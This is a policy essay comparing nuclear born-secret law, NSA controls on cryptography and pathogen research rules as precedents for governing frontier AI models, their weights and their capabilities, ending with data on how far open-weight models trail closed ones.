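In 1960 several American companies proposed to work on the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Atomic Energy Commission feared that cheap centrifuges would let other countries make bomb material in small plants that were easy to hide. But private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, and the United States wanted its own industry to compete with them, so the commission offered the companies permits rather than keeping them out. Each company would receive classified centrifuge data, share its own technical results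 with the commission and license its inventions to the government.

The commission's staff saw that companies uninterested in the government's data had no reason to accept this bargain. In April 1961 the commission closed the gap on paper by applying the permit rules to companies whether or not they wanted the data.

The commission's contractors soon pulled far ahead of private firms, and in 1964 the staff proposed to stop sharing centrifuge data with companies. Under a new regulation, Part 26, companies could continue research at their own expense but would need a permit to share any Restricted Data they produced. The staff's draft stated openly for the first time that the act covered people who had never worked on a government atomic project.

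Wayne Barrett, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, was not persuaded. He thought that controlling private data would have been such a drastic step that Congress would have authorized it explicitly. He found that, of the sections the commission relied on, one only stated a policy, while others concerned the commission's own disclosures or people with whom it already had a legal relationship. Franklin Parks, the commission's expert on the permit rules, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit" but replied that Barrett had ignored the mood of 1946, when the public and Congress had wanted to lock away the secret of the bomb.

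When the commission published the proposal in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called its legal basis "fragile" and said the rule would violate constitutional protections of speech and property. It also argued that the question of private data had not been clearly before Congress in 1946 or 1954. This last claim was too strong, because Hewlett quotes Secretary of War Robert Patterson telling senators in 1946 that existing espionage law did not stop anyone from communicating military information "discovered or developed by private persons". Congress had therefore heard about the gap, though the testimony does not show that the act was meant to close it.

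The commission narrowed the rule and removed its threat of criminal penalties, but critics were still not satisfied. In January 1969 the commissioners again sent the legal questions to outside lawyers, and the commission never issued Part 26.

Later that year KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, told the commission that it was trying to start nuclear fusion by firing lasers at small pellets of fuel. Hydrogen bombs also get their energy from fusion, so a private company was again producing information that the commission considered born secret. This time the commission negotiated contracts that paid the company nothing but bound it to keep certain information secret. The commission's general counsel had earlier called requiring private people to sign contracts "very unorthodox". The company agreed to the terms, which avoided a legal fight.

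The physicist Keith Brueckner, who worked at KMS's fusion company, applied for a patent on a fuel pellet in July 1970. That October the government placed the application under a secrecy order that lasted four years. After the order ended, the Patent Office refused the patent because it considered the pellet useful only in an atomic weapon. An appeals court overturned that decision in June 1980 because the pellet had civilian uses. The Energy Department had sided with Brueckner. The two secrecy laws, for patents and for atomic data, could thus delay a private inventor for years even when the government eventually agreed with him.

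The US government also scrutinized laser enrichment, which separates uranium isotopes with light. In 1976 the Energy Department's predecessor asked the Patent Office to watch for any laser meant for isotope separation, however weak. In 2001 the department determined that parts of a laser enrichment process invented by the Australian company Silex Systems were Restricted Data. Restricted Data controls could thus reach work that began in a private company abroad.

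These cases were fairly rare. Of the 1,117 patent secrecy orders that the department renewed in the year before the House report, 924 covered inventions by the department or its predecessors, and only 76 covered privately owned applications. The House committee's figures don't include work that companies avoided or kept to themselves, and that effect may be larger.

### *United States v. The Progressive*

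In February 1979, the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to classified documents and pieced the explanation together by reading public sources and questioning government scientists. The magazine, based in Madison, Wisconsin, opposed nuclear secrecy and wanted to show that it gave Americans a false sense of security.

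The magazine sent the article to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to rewrite them. The magazine refused, and on 9 March the Justice Department obtained an emergency order against publication. After a closed hearing, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, barring publication until the case ended.

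The government argued that Morland had combined public and original material into a fuller account than anyone had yet published, and that the combination could be secret even if many of the parts were not. It did not claim that he had stolen anything. In the Pentagon Papers case, several justices had stressed that Congress had given the government no power to stop the newspapers from publishing. The government also argued that the Atomic Energy Act gave it that power here.

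Warren agreed that the article contained ideas vital to the weapon that he could not find in public sources. He thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by avoiding "blind alleys", though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industrial base and skilled scientists. He compared publication to revealing troop movements in wartime, one of the few situations in which the Supreme Court had suggested that the government might block speech in advance. He wrote that most judges would choose life over freedom of the press if they had to pick one.

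The magazine appealed, and in July the Supreme Court refused to speed up the appeal. The appeals court heard arguments on 13 September. By then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California with an interest in nuclear weapons, had sent a letter containing much the same information to three members of Congress and several newspapers. On 15 September the Justice Department obtained an order against a student-run paper in Berkeley that was about to print the letter. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not on the department's list of the letter's recipients, published it. On 17 September the department gave up and asked the courts to lift both orders.

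The injunction had delayed publication for about six months, during which the government confirmed much of what it wanted to hide. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said in an unclassified affidavit that the article correctly described the weapon's basic principles in general terms. Before the lawsuit, a foreign reader would have had to guess whether a freelance writer had got it right. Four scientists at a government laboratory complained about the disclosure in a letter to a senator. The Energy Department classified the letter, then declassified it a day before a House hearing on the case.

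The department called the law a success because it had won court orders in both cases. Representative Paul McCloskey asked Fygi whether the threat of prosecution had mattered more than the law itself. Fygi replied that this "may very well be true in this case". The government prosecuted no one, and the magazine paid about $250,000 in legal costs. Under a settlement in September 1980, about 95 percent of the withheld court papers became public.

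### What the courts left undecided

Warren's decision was preliminary, no appeals court ruled on it, and the government abandoned the case before trial, so other judges need not follow it. Warren held that the act was not too vague or too broad, and that "communicates" includes printing something in a magazine. He did not directly discuss the born secret doctrine, though his order makes little sense unless he accepted some version of it.

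No court therefore gave a final answer to Barrett's 1965 question of whether Congress had given the commission authority over private data at all, or settled whether the First Amendment allows the government to declare a private person's own idea secret before seeing it. The magazine argued that a citizen cannot obey such a rule because she has no reliable way to find out what officials have declassified. Appeals courts had earlier disagreed on whether public information can count as secret. One had overturned the conviction of a man who sent Germany a report on American aircraft production, compiled from sources anyone could lawfully consult. Another had held that leaked secrets remain secret until an official releases them.

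The House committee promised a second report with findings on the act. McCloskey wanted Congress to define more clearly what was secret. But the current definition, which Mark and Scher quote, still has the broad wording of 1954.

### When an AI model supplies the information

The unsettled law now matters to AI companies because large language models can combine scattered facts, which is roughly what the government accused Morland of doing. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model whose answer explains how to build a nuclear weapon may well be communicating Restricted Data. The doctrine covers what a person works out independently, so it could also cover information that a model assembles from public material.

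The act allows the government to seek an order against anyone "about to" commit a violation, before any harm occurs. According to Zhang and Henderson, the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also issue a subpoena requiring a developer to let officials evaluate a model's answers. They suggest that what counts as Restricted Data depends on how the company releases the model. If it runs the model on its own servers and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers are Restricted Data. If it lets people download the weights, and users can reliably extract nuclear secrets from them, the weights or part of them might be born secret.

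A conviction would be harder to obtain than an injunction. The prosecution would have to show that the developer intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe the data would be used that way. Zhang and Henderson observe that Warren inferred this state of mind fairly easily from the danger of the information. They add that prosecutors could cite developers' public warnings that their models may pose nuclear risks. That would create a perverse incentive, since a company that tests its models carefully and reports the results would give prosecutors more evidence than one that does no testing.

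Their estimate that a developer faces a "high chance" of liability even for material synthesised from public sources seems too confident. It relies heavily on one judge's preliminary order. A court would also have to decide whether a company "communicates" an answer that its software generates at a user's request. If the company had installed filters and the user had deliberately defeated them, the company could reasonably argue that it did not make the disclosure. Also, not everything a model says about atomic physics is secret, because the government has declassified much of that information.

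The act also addresses only some of the concerns about AI. In practice, it puts a high wall around nuclear information, whether a person or a machine produces it, but does not cover biology or computer hacking. It also does not make a training method secret just because the resulting model may one day produce such information. Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers at what point a model raises legal questions and how to test for it. They also suspect that if ordinary models can reconstruct nuclear secrets, policy should focus more on later steps than on the information itself.

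### Atomic energy and AI compared

A country that learns how to design a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. McMahon's first bill reflected this by putting few limits on information while giving the government a complete monopoly over fissionable material. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 similarly relies on inspections of nuclear material and leaves most knowledge unrestricted. Much of the success of atomic control may therefore have come from guarding materials rather than ideas.

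The closest equivalent in AI to fissionable material is the advanced chip. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of them, and only a few companies can make them. This is the strongest part of the atomic analogy, and it supports strict control over a physical bottleneck. But chips have millions of legitimate uses, and a company can rent them in another country without possessing any. Better training methods also reduce the number needed. Physics sets a minimum amount of fissionable material for a bomb, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum number of chips for a dangerous model.

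A thief who steals a bomb design still has to build an enrichment plant, but a thief who steals model weights can skip training, the most expensive step. A single leak of weights could therefore do more damage than the leak of a bomb design, which is a good reason to guard unreleased weights closely. Guarding them is also feasible, because a company knows which files it needs to protect and usually wants to protect them.

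Hewlett estimates that barely 20 officials had formal access to information from all parts of the Manhattan Project. Even then, physicists outside the project guessed what was happening, and Soviet spies got inside. Knowledge of how to train a frontier model is spread among researchers at competing companies in several countries, who move between employers and learned much of it from published papers. To restrict that knowledge, the government would need to investigate and clear many of these people, including foreign citizens, or remove them from the work. Szilard's complaint about compartments would then apply to a field that depends heavily on researchers sharing code and comparing results. A rule limited to model weights would affect far fewer people, since most engineers can work on a model without being able to copy its weights.

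In 1946 the government owned the atomic laboratories, factories and materials, and was the only lawful customer for a bomb, so it could enforce secrecy as an employer would. The "born secret" doctrine was hardly necessary for people who had already signed security agreements. It began to cause trouble when companies did research with their own money. The AI industry resembles the centrifuge companies of 1960 more than the Manhattan Project. It has private capital, foreign competitors and commercial customers, and it does not depend on the government for technical knowledge.

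The centrifuge episode suggests that a government in this position has to bargain. The commission could offer companies secret data, but it failed to agree on a rule for those that did not want the data. With AI, the government might instead offer contracts, protection against foreign spies or access to computing power. Voluntary agreements on those terms could protect a company's weights, but they would be less useful if the company wanted to publish them, since it could decline to sign.

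Atomic energy had almost no civilian use when Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act. Complaints about secrecy multiplied once companies wanted to build reactors. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that outsiders did not dare publish original ideas about reactors. In 1956, a panel on peaceful uses had recommended that Congress limit born secret to nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission disagreed and said the system was not hindering civilian development, but it eventually declassified most reactor technology.

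The atomic experience counts against the broad version of the doctrine even in the nuclear field. AI has no obvious equivalent of weapon design that officials could restrict while leaving the rest alone, because civilian and military models use the same training methods. Officials could restrict particular capabilities, such as detailed help with making weapons, by limiting what a few models do or who may use them, while leaving the general methods open.

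McMahon's Senate committee warned in 1946 that atomic secrets were largely "secrets of nature" that other nations would discover, and that American protection was weakening every day. A rival can likewise find training methods by experiment. But weights are not secrets of nature, because a rival that trains its own model will get different ones. Secrecy can therefore protect a particular set of weights for as long as the company controls every copy, even if it cannot prevent a rival from building something equally capable.

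Open weights would be much harder to control than Hansen's letter was in 1979. Hansen had to mail it to each recipient, and the government knew who most of them were but still missed one newspaper. An order to take down a file of weights would not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

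## Cryptography and pathogen research as historical cases

In cryptography, researchers outside government developed sensitive knowledge that businesses wanted to sell, as AI companies do now. By the 1990s that knowledge also spread as software, so nobody could recall the copies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, tried for about 25 years to slow the spread of cryptographic knowledge. The US government has regulated research on dangerous pathogens mainly through conditions on federal grants, which do not bind privately funded researchers.

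### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s the NSA had cryptography largely to itself. A conventional code requires both parties to hold the same secret key, which they must exchange beforehand. That suits an army better than a computer network, where a thousand people who all want to write to each other privately would need 499,500 keys. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which each person has a pair of keys, one public and one private, so a thousand people need only a thousand pairs. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described a practical version, RSA, named after their initials.

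Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed people on both sides of the dispute, reports that NSA's historians wrote that the agency had regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified, even though none of the academics had used classified material. British government mathematicians had worked out the main ideas in secret between 1970 and 1974, and Britain did not disclose this until 1997. As far as anyone knows, the work did not leak before then, yet academics reached the same ideas within about four to six years.

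In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing from his home address, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its cryptography papers might violate arms export law. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, had earlier asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, but its staff refused to tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but told Hellman that the university could not pay his fine or serve his jail sentence if he were convicted. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two of his students' papers while they stood on the stage. No one was prosecuted, and a Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

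The Justice Department concluded in a May 1978 memorandum that the same arms regulations were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas from private researchers. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, points out that the memorandum was internal and not binding. The State Department kept the rules for another 18 years.

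### Two secrecy orders

NSA had more power over people who applied for patents, because under the Invention Secrecy Act it could obtain orders to keep their inventions secret. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist with a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant. On 21 April 1978 Davida received an order to keep the device secret. At about the same time NSA obtained an order against a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle had developed. Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts that the order stopped their attempts to start marketing it.

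Davida could hardly have obeyed the order. He told the House Committee on Government Operations that students in his office overheard the telephone call in which he first learned of it. The order also required him to name everyone who had the technical report, which his department might already have sent to anyone who asked. The university's chancellor protested, newspapers covered the dispute, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June, after about eight weeks.

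Admiral Bobby Inman, NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in the open literature. He set up a higher-level committee to review such requests. Its members disagreed about the scrambler, and Inman chose secrecy because he thought that was right in doubtful cases. The Patent Office lifted the scrambler order on 11 October 1978, after just under six months. Inman complained that by then the inventors' publicist was using NSA's interest to advertise the product.

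Few private inventors received such an order. In fiscal year 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications and issued 243 secrecy orders. All but 43 of those orders went to applications that arrived with security markings, usually because the government or one of its contractors had filed them. Inman also said that NSA would not have sought an order if Davida had published in a journal instead of applying for a patent. The MIT team's RSA algorithm had appeared in *Scientific American* in August 1977, before MIT applied for a patent that December, and the application drew no secrecy order.

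### The voluntary review

Inman wanted a power that did not depend on patents, and according to Corrigan-Gibbs, he first had a bill drafted on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. NSA's historians described the bill as "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free trade from Pentagon restrictions, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that might affect academic freedom. At Inman's request, the American Council on Education then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and NSA's general counsel.

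According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed that authors send manuscripts to NSA when they submitted them to a journal. NSA could ask for changes, deletions or delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the result or decline to take part.

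Davida was the group's only dissenter. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge with a direct use in real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. In 1981, the Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported that an NSF advisory committee also opposed the plan, calling it a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's purpose.

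Accounts conflict on how much researchers used the system. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers by 1982, a fair number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. NSA objected to two, and the parties settled both cases. But Pierce wrote two years later that the intended participants had "all but officially ignored" the system, a judgement he took from a 1982 book on NSA. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the procedure as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to research. Inman later recalled that it had lasted a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. The arrangement probably remained formally in effect after most authors had lost interest.

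Even a widely used system of this kind would not have addressed NSA's main worry, what Wallerstein calls a "blockbuster" paper. A researcher with a radical breakthrough has the strongest reasons to publish quickly, and under the scheme the journal received the manuscript at the same time as NSA. Wallerstein also thought the field was unusually easy to supervise because it had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, few troublesome papers, and an agency with the expertise to judge them. The 1982 National Academies panel concluded that the mechanism was unlikely to suit other research bearing on national security, but recommended considering it wherever similar conditions existed.

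### Grants, standards and IBM's secret

NSA had other means that did not require researchers' consent. From 1977 it reviewed cryptography proposals submitted to NSF. In August 1980 NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal because NSA wanted to pay for the work. He refused NSA's money, fearing that the agency would classify his results. Officials at White House level eventually decided that both agencies would continue to fund the field. Adleman got his NSF grant that December, but it required him to report any potentially secret results and delay publishing them for up to 60 days during a review. MIT negotiated different wording for Rivest.

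Reviewing proposals can fail to catch sensitive research. NSA had seen and approved the earlier grant application that supported Rivest's work on RSA. NSA historians later complained that the application's wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat".

Technical standards gave NSA more influence. In the mid-1970s the government was preparing a standard cipher, based on an IBM design, for its unclassified data. Banks and other businesses would also adopt it. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, NSA tried to have the key shortened from 64 bits to 48 and settled for 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so removing eight made the cipher 256 times easier to break by trying them all.

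NSA also suggested changes that strengthened the cipher against differential cryptanalysis, a method of attack that few people then knew about. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known the method by 1974 and had kept it secret after discussions with NSA. Academic cryptographers published it around 1990. IBM, a private company, had kept an important discovery secret for roughly 16 years at the government's request, without any order. It was willing to do so, few people knew the method, and it didn't need to publish the result to advance an academic career.

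### Export licences for encryption software

The arms export rules lasted longest. They treated encryption devices and software as munitions, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. This cost American industry little at first. Pierce puts total US exports of cryptographic devices in 1979 at $1.8 million. By the mid-1990s, however, anyone selling goods over the internet needed encryption, and software companies wanted to sell one product worldwide.

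US officials restricted encryption exports by key length. In 1996 most encryption software with keys longer than 40 bits remained on the munitions list, according to the National Research Council. Companies such as Netscape therefore offered a browser with strong encryption at home and a version with weaker encryption abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, tried enough of them to break a Netscape message in eight days, using computers at his laboratory and elsewhere. The limit was easy to administer, but the encryption it allowed became easier to break as computers improved.

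The Clinton administration proposed instead to allow strong encryption if the authorities could obtain the keys. The Clipper chip, which the White House announced in 1993, would encrypt telephone calls while official agents held a copy of each key for authorised wiretaps. Almost all the written comments the government received opposed the idea, but it adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in 1994. Few private customers bought the chip.

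Individuals were much harder to control than companies. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for nearly three years before prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996. Export rules did not restrict printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. The State Department also let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a textbook containing encryption code, but not a disk with the same code.

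### *Bernstein* and the relaxation of 1996 to 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and discuss it online. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence, and in 1995 he sued. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech, and in December that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Pierce had predicted much of this in 1984, when he argued that the rules lacked a guarantee of court review.

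By the time of her second ruling, President Bill Clinton had decided to move commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient export list. In 1997 Patel found that department's rules unconstitutional too. An appeals court panel agreed with her, two to one, in May 1999, because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion over scientific expression and did not provide for prompt review. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and Patel eventually dismissed what remained of the lawsuit.

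The panel had ruled only on source code, not object code. Because the court withdrew the opinion, neither its protection for source code nor that limit binds other judges, so the law on model weights is even less settled than the comparison with object code suggests. In a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court did hold in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it too sent the dispute back for reconsideration under the new rules.

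In January 2000, the Commerce Department issued rules that let companies export mass-market encryption with keys of any length after one technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. The rules also let anyone put free source code online after notifying the government. The department had loosened the limits in stages since 1996, first for companies that promised to build in access to keys and later for banks and other favoured industries.

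Bernstein's lawsuit probably hastened the change, but commercial pressure seems to have mattered more. The new rules freed finished products for export, which the panel's decision had not required. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and more than 250 members of the House had cosponsored a bill that would have lifted most of the controls. In July 1998 a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, broke a message encrypted with the 56-bit federal standard in 56 hours, using a machine that cost less than $250,000.

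The export rules restrained companies for years, since companies had products to sell and a great deal to lose, but they hardly restrained people who gave software away. In 2015, researchers found that many web servers still accepted keys that had been deliberately weakened for export, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

NSA's fears do not seem to have come true on the scale it expected. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that people adopted encryption much more slowly than he had predicted, so NSA lost less foreign traffic. After thieves stole parts of the F-35 fighter's designs, he said he would now be more interested in how quickly researchers could provide encryption to protect such information.

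### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported that altered forms of H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*. NIH asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to consider the risks.

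In December 2011 the board advised both journals to publish the main conclusions but leave out the methods and any details that would let others repeat the work. It had never recommended this before, and it had no power to enforce its advice. The editors were prepared to consider it if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. Nobody had a workable system for deciding who qualified. Reviewers and colleagues had already seen the results, and Fouchier had described his at a conference in Malta that September.

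Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. On 30 March, just over three months after recommending that the details be withheld, the advisory board reversed its position, having read revised versions and heard more from the authors. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's data and methods. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

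The Dutch government instead used export controls. It told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to an American journal counted as an export, and he applied for a licence under protest. The government granted it in April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but in 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether publishing research can be an export. The licence requirement applied regardless of who had funded the research.

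### Rules that follow federal money

The American government responded in March 2012 by telling its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an agency found a serious risk, it could ask the researchers to remove details, classify the work in line with NSDD-189, or stop funding it. The policy did not cover privately funded research.

This gap dates from the early years of genetic engineering. In 1976 NIH issued safety guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, which bound only institutions that received NIH funding. Many companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for every laboratory in the city, including privately funded ones. Biotechnology companies still moved there, and Cambridge became one of the industry's main centres.

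Federal law requires anyone who possesses pathogens or toxins on an official list, including a company using only its own money, to register with the government, pass security checks and get approval for a few kinds of experiment. But these rules apply only to the listed pathogens and toxins, and they govern the handling of samples more than what scientists may learn or publish.

From 2015, universities that received federal life science funding had to review experiments with the listed pathogens even if a private donor had paid for them, but institutions without such funding were still exempt. The scope of the rules remained confusing. In 2022 Boston University scientists created a hybrid coronavirus, and the university argued that it had not needed NIH's approval because it had used its own funds. NIH, which had helped pay for some of the underlying tools, began an inquiry.

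In May 2025 President Donald Trump halted federal funding for some experiments that might make pathogens more dangerous, and told his staff to prepare a strategy for research without federal funding. The full policy followed in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by a set of harmful outcomes, and potentially applies to any biological agent. An independent body will review borderline projects. Institutions must also monitor some of their research that has no federal funding, and those that break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

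In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who writes for a group campaigning against gain-of-function experiments, says the ban covers work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Purely computational research generally remains allowed. The White House will set up a group to watch how biology and AI develop together.

The policy is broader than the "few high walls" principle would suggest. Its critics even include Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter regulation. He thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict, as Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports. Researchers find it hard to tell in advance whether an experiment breaks the rules. Agencies will keep on hold 40 projects they suspended in 2025, about half of which concern tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and is treatable. The critics' fears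 are partly predictions, since agencies have until November to issue detailed guidance.

This policy still largely doesn't cover companies that take no federal money. The administration plans to seek legislation from Congress to address privately funded research. In 2023, Florida banned research in the state that enhances potential pandemic pathogens, whatever the source of funds.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

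Of the two cases, cryptography better shows the difficulty of restricting people who want to publish. Davida, Zimmermann and Bernstein all had reasons to resist, as developers of open-weight models would, and each had the sympathy of the press or the help of lawyers. Companies that keep their training methods private look more like IBM, which kept a secret for 16 years because it had agreed to. The failure of the secrecy orders is therefore weak evidence about whether a government could persuade a leading AI company to protect information it already wants to keep secret.

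Frontier AI also costs far more to develop. One person could write PGP, and a modest laboratory can do dangerous virology, but training a frontier model takes a fortune in chips and electricity. Neither cryptography nor pathogen research ever concentrated its main capability in a handful of firms. A government can negotiate with five companies more easily than with every programmer or biologist, so voluntary review of models before release may work better than the NSA's review of papers. But five companies can also lobby for rules that keep out competitors, and the two histories offer no evidence about how that would turn out.

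Conditions on federal grants are the part of the pathogen model that would transfer worst to frontier AI. NIH pays for so much American biology that few universities could afford to lose its support, but conditions on federal AI funding would not reach the companies that build frontier models. The rules on listed pathogens would transfer better, because they apply to anyone who holds the material. Similar rules could cover model weights, although a copied file is much easier to hide than a freezer of samples.

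The mild consequences in both fields are poor evidence about AI. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, so its spread brought benefits that offset the NSA's losses. A model that can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computers does not inherently favour defence in this way. No attack based on the H5N1 papers is publicly known, but a disaster with a small yearly probability could easily not happen in 14 years.

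The sample is biased as well as small. People know about Davida's order because he objected to it in public, and about the H5N1 advice because the government announced it. The British discovery of public-key cryptography and IBM's silence became public only when the people involved chose to disclose them. Secrets that are still kept leave little public evidence, so the known cases probably make secrecy look less effective than it has been.

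## Quantitative studies of how fast AI capability spreads and what secrecy costs

Researchers can measure how long a lead lasts more directly in AI than in the historical cases, because they can give a closed model and an open one the same tasks and count the months between their releases. Economists have also studied inventors whom the US government ordered to keep their inventions secret. These studies have many flaws, but they include ordinary cases as well as famous ones.

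### Where frontier work happens

Companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 listed in Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, and OpenAI alone made 19. Universities made one alone and five more with companies. Researchers pick the models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or heavy citation, so the list leaves out many small university models. These omissions hardly matter at the frontier, where the price of a training run keeps universities out.

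Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, a leading model of July 2025, though it marks the figure as speculative. In 2024 Princeton announced a cluster of 300 Nvidia H100 chips, which is large for a university. Running continuously at 40 percent of their rated speed, those chips would need more than 130 years to do that much arithmetic. Training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, would take them about five and a half years.

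In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) acknowledged that the recent shift in AI had "occurred mostly outside of Government" and told the National Science Foundation to share computing power with universities through a pilot programme. That helps academics study and adapt models, but it does not enable them to compete with OpenAI.

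University researchers train almost none of the leading models, but they still contribute methods, which cost much less to develop. FlashAttention, which Stanford researchers published in 2022, changes how chips move data while running a transformer, which speeds up training without altering the result. Companies across the industry now use it. A rule that made such methods secret would therefore fall partly on researchers who still publish their work openly.

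The companies have meanwhile become more secretive. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with fully open code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI. Developers released 45 models through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. This was the most common form of release, followed by weights that anyone could download and use without restriction.

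The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers grade large developers out of 100 on what they disclose, also suggests that openness is declining. Its average score fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the Stanford survey. The graders added questions and companies between editions, so part of the fall may come from those changes. Still, the assumption behind NSDD-189 that researchers will publish if left alone no longer holds at the frontier.

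### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better.

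The estimated lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and they counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This test is generous to the open model, and the average lag rose to six months when they required it to have the higher score outright.

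Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how the stricter test works. It scored 151.6, higher than GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but lower than Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release, and the lag grew each day until a better open model arrived.

Earlier estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier varied widely. A 2024 Epoch report put the lag at 5 to 22 months depending on the task (cited in *Beyond the Binary*, 2026). In October 2025 Epoch AI found that it had averaged three months since the start of 2023. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used outside data and put it at four to eight months. More recently, Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's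 Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

All of these figures probably understate how far open models lag. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. Epoch also cannot score models that companies have not released, which may be their best. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and that some hosts may serve degraded versions, which would make the gap look larger.

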